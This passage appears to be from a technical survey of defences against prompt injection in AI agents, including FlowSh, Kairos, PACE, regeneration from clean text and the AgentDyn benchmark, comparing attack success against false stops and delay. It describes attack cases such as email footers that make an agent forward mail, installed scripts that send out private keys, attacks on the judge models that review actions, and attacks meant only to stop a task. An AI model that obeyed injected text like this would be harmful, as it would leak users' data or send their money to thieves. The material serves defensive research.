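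FlowSh can't take back messages to other computers, so it checks each request before sending it. This includes requests that only read a web page, since a page's address can carry stolen data. If the policy forbids a request, FlowSh returns an error and lets the command continue. It then gives the agent a reference number for the blocked destination. If the agent submits that number with its next command, FlowSh asks the user for approval before running it, and the approval covers only that command.

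FlowSh stores each file's labels with the file itself, so they survive when the conversation ends or the computer restarts.

Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks they had written themselves, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. They ran each task three times. They also wrote 19 attacks and assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the injected text, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injections.

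One set of runs had a simulated approver that refused every call an attack had influenced and approved all others. The other set had no approver.

| Defence | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, perfect approver | Tasks completed, nobody to ask | Attacks that succeeded, nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 6.7 | 96.1% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 5.7 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 7.7% |
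| Strict sandbox | 0.0 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's conversation only | 1.8 | 60.8% | 35.3% | 0% |
| FlowSh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 58.8% | 0% |

A sandbox is a restricted environment with fixed lists of permitted files and websites. The standard sandbox combines two of Claude Code's own configurations. With the perfect approver, the researchers counted an approval for every call that a defence couldn't guarantee was safe. The figure of 6.7 therefore applies to a cautious product that asks about every doubtful call, and many real products ask less often.

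The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench, a public set of 89 command-line tasks. FlowSh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the sandbox that allows everything. It completed 67.8% of runs, compared with 77.5%. Of its 86 failures, 21 happened because the task needed a program that keeps running in the background, and FlowSh ends every program when its command finishes. Another 44 were on tasks that the unprotected agent failed every time. With nobody available to give approval, FlowSh still completed 61.8% of runs.

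The office tasks suffered much more when nobody could approve. The loss came entirely from one group of tasks:

| Data the task needs | Runs completed, perfect approver | Runs completed, nobody to ask | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Some untrusted, none confidential | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Some untrusted, some confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 | 2.48 |

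All the tasks without untrusted data succeeded. When tasks included untrusted data and nobody could give approval, 12 of 33 runs succeeded. But untrusted data alone caused no failures. FlowSh allows a network request if everything the command has seen is trusted, or if the destination may read all of it. Public data may go anywhere, so a task that uses only public web pages never breaks this rule. Once an agent has read both untrusted text and a confidential file, it can't contact most websites without approval.

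Ana's invoice belongs to this last group, since the agent reads outside email and has access to the firm's bank data. But FlowSh's network rule might not stop a payment to a thief. If the operator has listed the bank as allowed to see the firm's data, the request may go out whatever account number it contains. The operator could prevent this by requiring trusted data for every request to the bank, but then Ana's payment would need approval too.

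The six failures with a perfect approver each happened because the agent itself avoided a necessary step, such as opening a link in an untrusted bug report. An agent that sees the labels can be more cautious than the gate requires.

### Whether people read the prompts

A real approver is less reliable than the simulated one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so a careful user might also approve 93% of them. But if users approve at that rate whatever the prompt says, they would also let through about 93% of attacks. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these cases, although the decline in attention suggests that some approvals are careless.

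FlowSh may reduce this problem by sending the approver fewer requests before an attack. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the injected text reached the model, the first request the approver saw was the attack. FlowSh made an average of 1.2 requests before the approver blocked the attack, compared with 4.1 for the sandbox that allows everything.

FlowSh can also show users more useful information than an ordinary approval prompt does. In one example, a research paper contains an instruction to install a comparison program. The ordinary prompt shows an installation command that looks like the ones the user has just approved. FlowSh would show that the command overwrites protected files and may leak a confidential design document. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this helps people decide. Denying a request also discards the command's harmless changes, which gives a busy user a reason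 to approve.

### Kairos: letting the agent continue while the decision waits

FlowSh decides on file changes as soon as the command ends, when legitimate work and the first step of an attack can look identical. Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, waits longer. In their example, an online guide tells the agent to install a small script that runs whenever a programmer saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides do the same. Kairos keeps the script in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request, and the attempt is good reason for Kairos to discard the script too.

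Kairos runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine and handles three kinds of action differently:

- It makes file changes in a temporary copy.
- It holds back requests that change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in answer so that it can continue.
- It decides immediately about requests to fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer.

The policy allows an action if the values that direct it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source. It can also forbid some actions outright. A judge, either a person or a language model, decides the rest but can't overrule a prohibition. The judge receives a plain description of each value's origin, because a language model tends to treat the label "untrusted" as a verdict.

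Everything the agent does after a doubtful action may depend on it, so Kairos keeps or discards that action and everything after it together. But it can't remove the stand-in answer from the agent's conversation, so it tells the agent which actions never happened.

With GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, Kairos reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, it completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. The version that refuses every doubtful action completed only 42.7%, and its attack success rate was about the same as that of Kairos. In runs without attacks, the policy allowed 83% of actions without the judge, and the judge approved all but one of the rest.

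These tests used AgentDojo's simulated tools instead of the virtual machine, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. The judge also has to read untrusted text, which can manipulate it. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded. Those successes were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

Repeated holds reduce task completion. On AgentDyn's changeable tasks under attack, runs with one held action kept 90% of their completion rate, but runs with two or more kept 62%. The judge's approval covers a single action, so Kairos also holds any later action that uses the same untrusted value.

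This design would work badly for a bank payment. If Kairos held the payment and returned a stand-in answer, the agent would continue as though it had paid Ana. The bank would ask for its code only after Kairos released the request, and by then the agent might already have finished.

Kairos and FlowSh can discard an action only because they held it back. Once money has reached Ana's bank, undoing the payment requires a new action, such as asking for a refund. That action needs its own authority, and it fails if the recipient refuses. A thief will refuse, so undoing protects best against mistakes among people who cooperate.

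### Repairing the call

PACE tries to repair a doubtful call, using two checks just before a tool runs. The path check looks for a recorded route to an unsafe effect from protected data or from text an attacker may have influenced. If it finds one, it selects the least disruptive way to cut the route, such as blocking the call, rewriting an argument or giving the tool read-only access. The effect check tests whether the user's request covers what the call would do.

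A repair can change a call's effects, as when PACE replaces one recipient with another. The design that Li and colleagues prove sound therefore checks the call again after a rewrite and refuses it if the check fails. The version they tested is looser and can apply repairs without checking again. It can also restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. The restored call is still authorised, but the proof that no attacker-influenced data reaches the effect may no longer hold.

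This looser version had the lowest or tied for the lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks. On the full benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most three percentage points lower than an undefended agent's.

Very little of this came from rewriting calls. In a separate study of PACE's components on a sample of AgentDyn tasks, the path check alone blocked every attack but also every legitimate task. Adding the effect check raised completion to 36.7%, compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent. PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls but never carried out a rewrite. The tasks were recovered because the effect check overrode the path check's blocks. The complete system finished only 33.3% of the tasks in this sample, so the three-point limit doesn't hold for every set of tasks.

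Rewriting Ana's payment would require the correct account number. Without it, PACE can only block the call or let it through.

### Starting the step again from clean text

Another response is to discard the doubtful text and have the agent redo the step. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* with a planner agent that describes a program and a coder agent that writes it. An attacker leaves the useful description in the planner's message but adds an instruction to send the program's results to a stranger.

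Software outside the models checks what the finished program would do. If the program goes beyond what the task and policy allow, the system does the following:

1. It sets aside the planner's message, the rejected program and anything recorded as derived from them.
2. It extracts factual claims from the message and looks each one up in records that the attacker can't change.
3. It gives the coder a new prompt with the original task, the permitted effects, the confirmed facts and the general reason for the rejection.
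4. It checks the new program by the same rules, and blocks it if no attempt passes.

Confirmed facts come from the trusted records, not from the planner's wording. The system drops any claim that is ambiguous or unsupported.

Xu and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler responses, allowing two attempts in each case. When the coder retried with the attacker's message and the rejected program still in its input, it produced a correct and safe program in at most 8.5% of cases across three small models and two sets of programming problems. With a prompt containing only the original task, the larger Qwen model succeeded in about 85% of cases on the easier set, compared with about 83% under the full procedure. These problems didn't require the planner's message, and both Qwen models did slightly better without the recovered facts. The third model, Mistral-7B, did better with the full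 procedure, which raised its success rate on the harder set from about 25% to 34.4%.

The procedure helped all three models when the coder needed information from the message. In tests where the original task left out a necessary detail, recovering the confirmed facts instead of only dropping the message raised the success rate by 2 to 44.5 percentage points across six settings. The largest gain was from 18.5% to 63.0%. None of the released programs in these tests had an unauthorised effect.

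In every test of this kind, the missing detail was already in the trusted records. If Ana's account number appeared only in her email, the system would drop it, and the agent couldn't pay her.

### Attackers who want a stop

An attacker who can't redirect Ana's payment might still want to prevent it. If the gate ends the run at the first broken trace, the attacker needs only a line in her footer that makes the agent try to forward mail. The gate would block the forwarding, but Ana wouldn't be paid. If the gate denied only the forwarding and let the run continue, the agent could still make the payment.

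Tests of Kairos suggest that attacks can disrupt an agent's work even when they fail. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 51.7% when it wasn't attacked. The undefended agent's completion rate hardly changed, at 55.5% and 53.3%. These attackers were trying to make the agent do something, and an attacker who only wanted to stop it might disrupt more work. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model, so their results don't measure this.

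Asking the user gives attackers another opportunity. They could send many emails that each lead to a harmless but doubtful action, and put the real attack in the last one. FlowSh's tests don't cover this tactic. A harness could limit it by setting aside a source after the user denies a request that came from it. But a thief who can write in Ana's name could then get her real invoices set aside too, unless the harness can tell the two senders apart.

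## False stops and delay

A gate's value depends partly on the share of legitimate tasks it stops. Most tests instead measure the share of legitimate calls it blocks, and a low rate per call can still interrupt many tasks. A gate also slows the work it allows, most of all when it has to wait for a person's answer.

### Per call and per task

The false-stop rate per call is the number of legitimate calls the gate blocks, divided by all legitimate calls. The rate per task is the share of legitimate tasks in which the gate blocks at least one legitimate call. Suppose the gate wrongly blocks each call with probability *p*, independently of the others. A task of *n* calls then avoids a false stop with probability

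(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 1%, about 93% of 7-call tasks and 61% of 50-call tasks would run without a false stop. Keeping wrongly stopped tasks to 5%, the limit Bhattarai and Vu propose, would require *p* to be at most about 0.7% for a 7-call task and 0.1% for a 50-call task.

Both lengths are realistic. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The median request led to 2 tool calls and the average request to 10.8, while one request in ten led to 30 or more. The average session contained 101 calls. At *p* = 1%, a session of that length would have a 36% chance of avoiding a false stop.

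Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, reports both rates for filters that screen tool outputs for injections. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which produced 339 harmless outputs, and counted a task as blocked if the filter flagged any of its outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula gives the predictions in the third column:

| Filter | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
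|---|---|---|---|
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula works well for the first three filters. It overestimates the number of blocked tasks for Prompt Guard 1, probably because that filter's false alarms cluster in fewer tasks.

Provenance gates are likely to have clustered errors too, because a fixed rule produces the same result each time the same case comes up. AGATE's eight refusals, for example, fell on six of 11 harmless tasks, and SPA's label checks rejected about half of its trials. At a given error rate per call, clustering reduces the number of tasks affected, but it is worse for users whose work often triggers the errors, such as a firm that often pays new suppliers.

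### Recovering from a false stop

A false stop doesn't always ruin the task. If the agent finds another way to continue after a share *r* of false stops, the chance of finishing without getting stuck becomes

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the agent found a safer alternative after four of seven denials. If an agent recovered from false stops at that rate (*r* = 4/7) and each call had a 1% chance (*p*) of a false stop, a 50-call task would have an 81% chance of finishing, instead of 61% without recovery.

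*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows how much recovery can matter. Its system checks the requests that a command makes to the operating system, and a language model decides the doubtful ones. The researchers compared it with five other defences on 85 programming tasks. The table includes three of them: AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each command; a version of Llama Guard that labels each command safe or unsafe; and AgentSentinel, which ends a program after a model judges one of the program's actions unsafe.

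| Defence | Harmless calls with a block | Harmless calls that failed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.5% |
| AgentSentinel | 2.5% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 3.4% | 0.25% | 72.9% |
| AgentSpec | 25.9% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard | 71.6% | 71.6% | 1.2% |

With only 85 tasks, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. AgentBouncer's blocks did little damage because most commands could still run despite them. For instance, a command that lists files may try to read the system's list of users to show their names. If the gate blocks this, the command shows user numbers instead. AgentSpec blocked every use of Python, so the agent submitted mostly untested code, yet it still solved most tasks. Llama Guard blocked so much that the agent could hardly work.

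Recovery is much harder when no other action can replace the blocked one. *TACT-Bench* tests agents in conversations where users may try to manipulate them. One of its defences, Policy-Guard, holds some calls until the agent has completed a checklist, which can include getting explicit confirmation. In 1,242 harmless conversations, Policy-Guard blocked 175 authorised calls that it later allowed and 147 that it never allowed (*TACT-Bench*, 2026). The 147 calls occurred in 101 conversations, and the agent failed the task in 100 of these. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, since total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without a defence to 174 with Policy-Guard.

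Policy-Guard also blocked 52 calls that the task didn't authorise. Agents make mistakes even without an attacker, so a block during a harmless task is not always a false stop.

### When attacks are rare

Even with a low false-stop rate, most stops can be false. Let *b* be the share of calls that are attacks and *d* the share of attacks the gate blocks. The share of stops that are justified is then

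*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *p*).

Suppose one call in 10,000 is an attack, and the gate blocks 95% of attacks and 0.4% of legitimate calls. In a million calls, it would block 95 of the 100 attacks and about 4,000 legitimate calls, so only 2.3% of its stops would be justified. For half of its stops to be justified, the gate could block only about one legitimate call in 10,500.

A larger share of an injection filter's alerts are also false when injections are rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that 89% of one filter's alerts would be correct if one text in ten contained an injection, but only 7% if one in a thousand did. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector set to catch 80% of hijacked runs raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were hijacked. The ratio also depends on the harmless runs, because the detector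 is more likely to flag those that resemble attacks.

A long series of false stops can make a human reviewer careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands while coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

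Anthropic was promoting that reviewer, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Still, the study supports the suspicion that many people approve prompts without reading them, which approval rates alone couldn't confirm.

### False-stop rates in daily use

Workloft, a small company, published figures from its own agents in December 2026. *Read the web, lose the shell* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a gate that marks a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content. The gate then blocks a short list of dangerous actions, such as reading secrets, uploading data to unknown hosts and running downloaded code.

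Of the 8,166 calls replayed through the gate from 66 real sessions, 72% came after untrusted content, so a rule that refused every call from that point would have stopped most of the work. The narrow rule would have blocked 80 calls, or 0.98%. Most of these were genuine uploads, and the gate provides a logged way to let them through.

An average session had 124 calls, and the formula gives a session of that length about a 30% chance of having no blocks. The actual share of uninterrupted sessions is probably higher, because sessions vary in length and blocks tend to cluster.

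Workloft tuned its rules on the same sessions, so the 0.98% is probably optimistic. It also reports no false blocks in a sample of 50 real calls made after untrusted content. This adds little evidence, because at the full replay's rate, about half of such samples would contain no blocks.

Two larger companies provide better evidence, although their gates rely on a model's judgement rather than lineage. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. At that rate, about 18% of 50-call tasks would have at least one false stop.

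OpenAI's snapshot covers 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. If all seven denials were mistakes, the false-stop rate would be 0.07% per action, and about 3.4% of 50-action tasks would have at least one false stop. In a separate test, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the out-of-sandbox actions that users had approved.

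These figures come mostly from programmers at AI companies, who can give their agents a well-defined workspace. They are a rough guide to the rate a lineage gate would have to match, but they don't show whether it could. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't even receive tool results, so it can't check whether the agent found a value in one or made it up.

Both companies let the agent continue after a denial. Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask. Anthropic argues that if every false stop ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

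### Narrow and broad rules

A narrower rule usually causes fewer false stops but misses more attacks. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, with a quick filter that is meant to err towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The second stage removes most of the false stops but lets through more harmful actions:

| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
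|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so the 17% is uncertain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A lineage gate can make the same mistake if it traces an action to a request but can't determine what the request authorised.

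The first version of Workloft's gate would have blocked 1.76% of real calls. Narrowing five rules reduced this to 0.98%, and the gate still blocked 31 of 32 test attacks. But 32 attacks are too few to show that the change made no difference to security.

The trade-off is easier to see with an adjustable threshold. Ali and colleagues gave each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and refused those above a chosen limit, in addition to applying fixed rules:

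| Risk limit | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

Lowering the limit from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that the lower limit is better for anyone who considers one attack worse than about 0.84 refused requests. But their test contained about twice as many attacks as legitimate requests. With one attack per 1,000 legitimate requests, the same change would refuse about 1,650 legitimate requests for each additional attack it blocked.

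A stop-on-broken-lineage rule also has to block actions whose records are incomplete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor that follows lineage across an agent's steps and blocks anything that breaks the user's restrictions or that it can't classify. With a small Llama model as the agent, the monitor reduced harmful outcomes in 120 attacked runs from 52 to 6. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless runs without the monitor and 100 with it.

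When the researchers withheld some of the records, harmful outcomes rose only to 8, but the agent completed 76.7% of harmless runs, down from 83.3% with full records. The incomplete records therefore mostly reduced how much work the agent completed. Removing all the lineage links raised harmful outcomes to 18, so the links contributed to security.

### What slows an agent down

**Rules and signatures.** Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. Ali and colleagues measured a median of about 0.0005 milliseconds (ms) for a policy decision, near the limit of what their clock could measure. Signing a record took 0.023 ms and checking a signature took 0.067 ms. With all their checks on, including a signed record of every decision, the median was about 0.1 ms. These times exclude network delays and come from a single machine.

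Running the software around a check can take far longer than the check's decision. Workloft's gate decides in 0.006 ms but adds about 33 ms to each call, mostly from starting a Python program. The lineage monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* adds a median of 24 ms per check and needs no model call.

**Input monitoring.** FlowSh took 412–982 ms per shell call, compared with 61–78 ms for a permissive sandbox. Most of the extra time went into identifying the files the command had read and looking up their labels. Network requests take longer because FlowSh must do this both before sending the request and after the command ends. Kim and colleagues think they could shorten the delay by preparing the sandbox in advance.

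Whole tasks took 17–34% longer with FlowSh and used 17–55% more tokens. The agent made more model calls, and each call had to include descriptions of additional tools and instructions about labels.

**Extra model calls.** AgentBouncer's model took 3.3 seconds to judge a request. A typical task produced about 28,000 requests to the operating system, but fixed rules and reused decisions settled all but about eight. Without these shortcuts, judging the requests for one task would take more than 25 hours. Even with them, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

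In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, with GPT-4o as the model.

The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL raised input tokens from about 1.8 million to 2.95 million and output tokens from 13,120 to 456,105. Much of the output consisted of the planner's long, branching plans. The defended agent also had up to five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase.

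**Waiting for a person.** In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 33 seconds with a summary of what the action would bring about, given the agent's earlier steps. Participants approved 55% of the harmful requests with the ordinary prompt and 24% with the summary. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had more reason to be alert than most users do.

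These volunteers were already looking at the screen, whereas real users may be doing something else. According to SyFI TraceLab, the website for Zhu and colleagues' project, developers took a median of about 86 seconds to send their next message, but one wait in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. These gaps include time spent reading the agent's answer and deciding what to ask next, so they are only a rough guide to how long an approval would take.

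### A time budget for 50 calls

Suppose a programming task needs 50 shell commands, with one model step before each. Zhu and colleagues found that model time averaged 11.5 seconds per step and tool calls averaged 16.8 seconds each, so the task would take about 24 minutes without a gate. The table adds the delays measured for different systems, as though one gate used all of those systems.

| Source of delay | Time each | Number | Total |
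|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating rules | 0.0005 ms | 50 | 0.025 ms |
| Full decision with signatures | 0.1 ms | 50 | 5 ms |
| Starting the checking program | 33 ms | 50 | 1.7 s |
| Monitoring inputs, as in FlowSh | 0.35–0.9 s | 50 | 18–45 s |
| Review by a second model | 3.3 s | 8 | 26 s |
| One question to a person, median wait | 86 s | 1 | 86 s |
| One question, slowest tenth of waits | Over 15 min | 1 | Over 15 min |

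The automatic checks add 45 to 73 seconds in total, or about 3–5% of the original time. One question with a median wait adds more time than that. The average wait was around 40 minutes because a few waits were very long, so one question could easily take longer than the task. The automatic checks would take longer than the median wait only if the second model reviewed far more calls; reviewing all 50 would take 165 seconds.

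Spending computer time to avoid questions is therefore usually worthwhile. FlowSh's monitoring takes less time over 50 calls than the median wait for one answer, and on office tasks it reduced approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2. Avoiding false stops matters even more when nobody is there to answer. At a false-stop rate of 1% per call, a 50-call job has a 39% chance of at least one false stop. If each stop needs the user's approval, a job started in the evening may then wait until morning.

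## Legitimate instructions that arrive during the task

Some steps become necessary only after the agent reads outside content, which often includes the instructions for them. In the errand with Ana's invoice, such content gives the agent the idea to enter the bank's code and also the idea to forward the mailbox.

Suppose the records of these two actions look the same, each listing the user's request and a piece of untrusted text. A gate that relies only on the record must then allow both actions or block both. To allow the code and block the forwarding, the gate needs more information, for example that the bank decides how its customers confirm payments, or that the user agrees to the step. Supplying that information is a form of endorsement.

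How often the problem arises depends on how much the user leaves unspecified. *AutoDojo* sorts requests into three levels. "Pay €480 to this account" gives the action and its values, "Pay the invoice Ana sent me" gives only the action, and "Do what Ana's email says" gives neither. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests at the third level. The levels can blur, as with the bank's code, because a request that names its action may still turn out to need another one.

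### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 to test defences on such tasks. Its 60 user tasks cover shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, with 20 in each group. Every task forces the agent to revise its plan, and the agent can't finish without acting on at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications. Pairing the user tasks with the injected goals in the same group gives the attack cases:

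20 × 9 + 20 × 9 + 20 × 10 = 560.

Many of the helpful instructions are routine. The bank emails a one-time code for any transaction over $500, and a GitHub conflict message includes an instruction to fetch the latest version first. Others look risky. One friend recommends a website that gives discount coupons to anyone who enters the email address of their shopping account, and another asks the user to buy a light bulb and includes her own username and password. A defence that blocks such a step can make the agent fail the task, though some firms would want their agents to block it.

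The injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising banner. AgentDojo, by contrast, sometimes puts injections in the main text of an honest person's website, which makes it unclear whether the owner or an attacker wrote them.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table gives the range of results across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Meta SecAlign has a single result because it is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions.

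| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 55–57% | 12–38% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 52–63% | 49–56% | 11–31% |
| Spotlighting | 55–58% | 52–57% | 4–28% |
| ProtectAI | 0–2% | about 1% | 0–1% |
| PIGuard | 10–12% | 1–3% | 1–2% |
| PromptGuard2 | 57–60% | 17–28% | 8–27% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Tool Filter | 2–8% | 0.5–5% | 0–4% |
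| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7–25% | 6–16% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% | 27–34% | 1–3% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call, and Spotlighting marks tool output as untrusted. Both leave helpful instructions in the tool output, so the agent can still finish its tasks, but many injections also succeed.

The filters ProtectAI and PIGuard usually mistook helpful instructions for attacks. A third filter, PromptGuard2, let most helpful instructions through, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed. With GPT-4o, the task completion rate therefore fell from 60.0% without attacks to 20.8% with them.

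Tool Filter chooses the tools for a task at the start. A request to buy something doesn't obviously need the email tool, so the filter removes it, and the agent can't fetch a code from email when the shop asks for one. CaMeL has the same problem but is stricter, because its program is complete before the agent reads the shop's page. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, so its perfect security score adds no evidence beyond the AgentDojo results.

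Progent and DRIFT can change their restrictions during a task. Progent uses a model to decide which tools the agent may use, and to update the decision as results arrive. With AgentDyn's larger sets of tools, Progent often made mistakes, which accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT writes an initial plan with constraints and has a validator judge departures from it. DRIFT preserved more work than any other system-level defence, but its initial plan still ruled out many necessary steps.

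Meta SecAlign had the best balance. It completed 55% of the tasks, while its base model completed only 10%. Training against injections seems unlikely to have caused that increase by itself. The base model may have had trouble with the benchmark's tool format.

### How far to trust the AgentDyn results

AgentDyn shares three authors with DRIFT and PIGuard, so those authors had no obvious reason to make defences look bad. Its choice of models matters more. The main comparison uses older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks against it succeeded. With DRIFT, it completed 28.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. In the attacked runs, the agent completed about 64 fewer tasks for every attack that DRIFT prevented.

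That comparison is fair only if the attacks are realistic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are weak against recent models. Attacks they wrote by hand for AgentDyn's scenarios raised the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 to 3.0%. Stronger search methods might find more effective attacks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% succeeded after *AutoDojo* rewrote them.

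The agents had often stopped to ask the user about unexpected steps, including requests for a code, so the researchers told them, "Complete all tasks automatically without requesting user confirmation." This kept the runs going but removed the simplest way to approve a new step, which is to ask the user. AgentDyn therefore measures how defences perform when nobody can answer a question. The benchmark is also small enough that a single task changes a completion rate by 1.7 percentage points.

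Later defences have scored better. With no attack, Kairos came close to GPT-4o's undefended completion rate. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which presents a rule-based monitor, reports a 48.3% completion rate and no successful attacks. It attributes the remaining loss to the difficulty of telling benign instructions from malicious ones.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check each proposed call before it runs. The training data paired runs that were identical until one took a safe action and the other an unsafe one. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, 66.7% of AgentDyn's tasks were completed and 9.3% of the attacks succeeded. With an earlier version of the checker, which lacked a training step to correct a bias towards blocking, 60.0% of tasks were completed and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Small agents still struggle even with defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*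 (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to resist injections, and it completed 10.0% of tasks.

Kairos and StepGuard both recover work by letting a model judge whether a step fits the task. A gate that follows premise 1 has to get this information from another source.

### Asking the user

The user can endorse a new step most directly by approving it. For the bank's code, the harness could show the user which message the agent wants to open and which site will receive the code. If the user approves, the record contains a principal's decision, and the payment can go ahead.

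An attacker can still influence what the user sees. A thief who knows the user's password can make the bank send a genuine code, then publish a page that asks for it. The prompt "Enter the bank's code to finish the payment?" would look the same as it does for a legitimate payment. If the prompt names the site receiving the code, the user has a chance to notice, but people who approve most prompts without reading them will probably miss it.

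Approval works best when the user has information the gate lacks. For example, a user knows whether they are paying an invoice at that moment, so they can judge whether a request for a code is legitimate.

### Naming trusted sources in advance

An operator can also decide before the task that certain sources may prompt certain steps. For example, when the bank's own site requests a code during a payment, a rule could let the agent read the newest message from the bank's address and enter the code on that site. The agent would then follow the bank's request without asking, but it would still ask about the line in Ana's footer because no rule lets her emails prompt an action.

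Such a rule needs to cover only particular fields of a source. A bank's website also shows payment descriptions, which are written by whoever sends the money. If the rule trusted every word on the site, a thief could pay the user one cent and put an instruction in the description. Li and colleagues make a similar point about shopping sites, where text in the site's own controls is more reliable than text in a customer review.

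An attacker who can't write to the trusted field may still affect when the rule applies, for instance by making the bank send a code. The rule limits the damage because the code can only go back to the bank. It doesn't help with shops or services the operator never listed, and open-ended tasks involve many of those.

### Agreement between independent sources

For some facts, the gate can require several sources to agree. In the September 2026 system of Pandey and colleagues, a model reads each document separately, and software compares the values it extracts. Suppose *N* independent sources report a value, and an attacker controls at most *k* of them. The true value then has at least *N* − *k* votes, and a false one has at most *k*. The software accepts a value if it has at least *N* − *k* votes and no other value does. A false value can't reach that number if

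*k* < *N* − *k*, or *N* > 2*k*.

Three sources are enough to recover the true value when one is corrupt, and five are enough when two are corrupt. A simpler rule accepts a value only if all the sources agree, and otherwise refers the case to a person. An attacker would have to control every source to get a false value past this rule, but would need to control only one to stop the payment.

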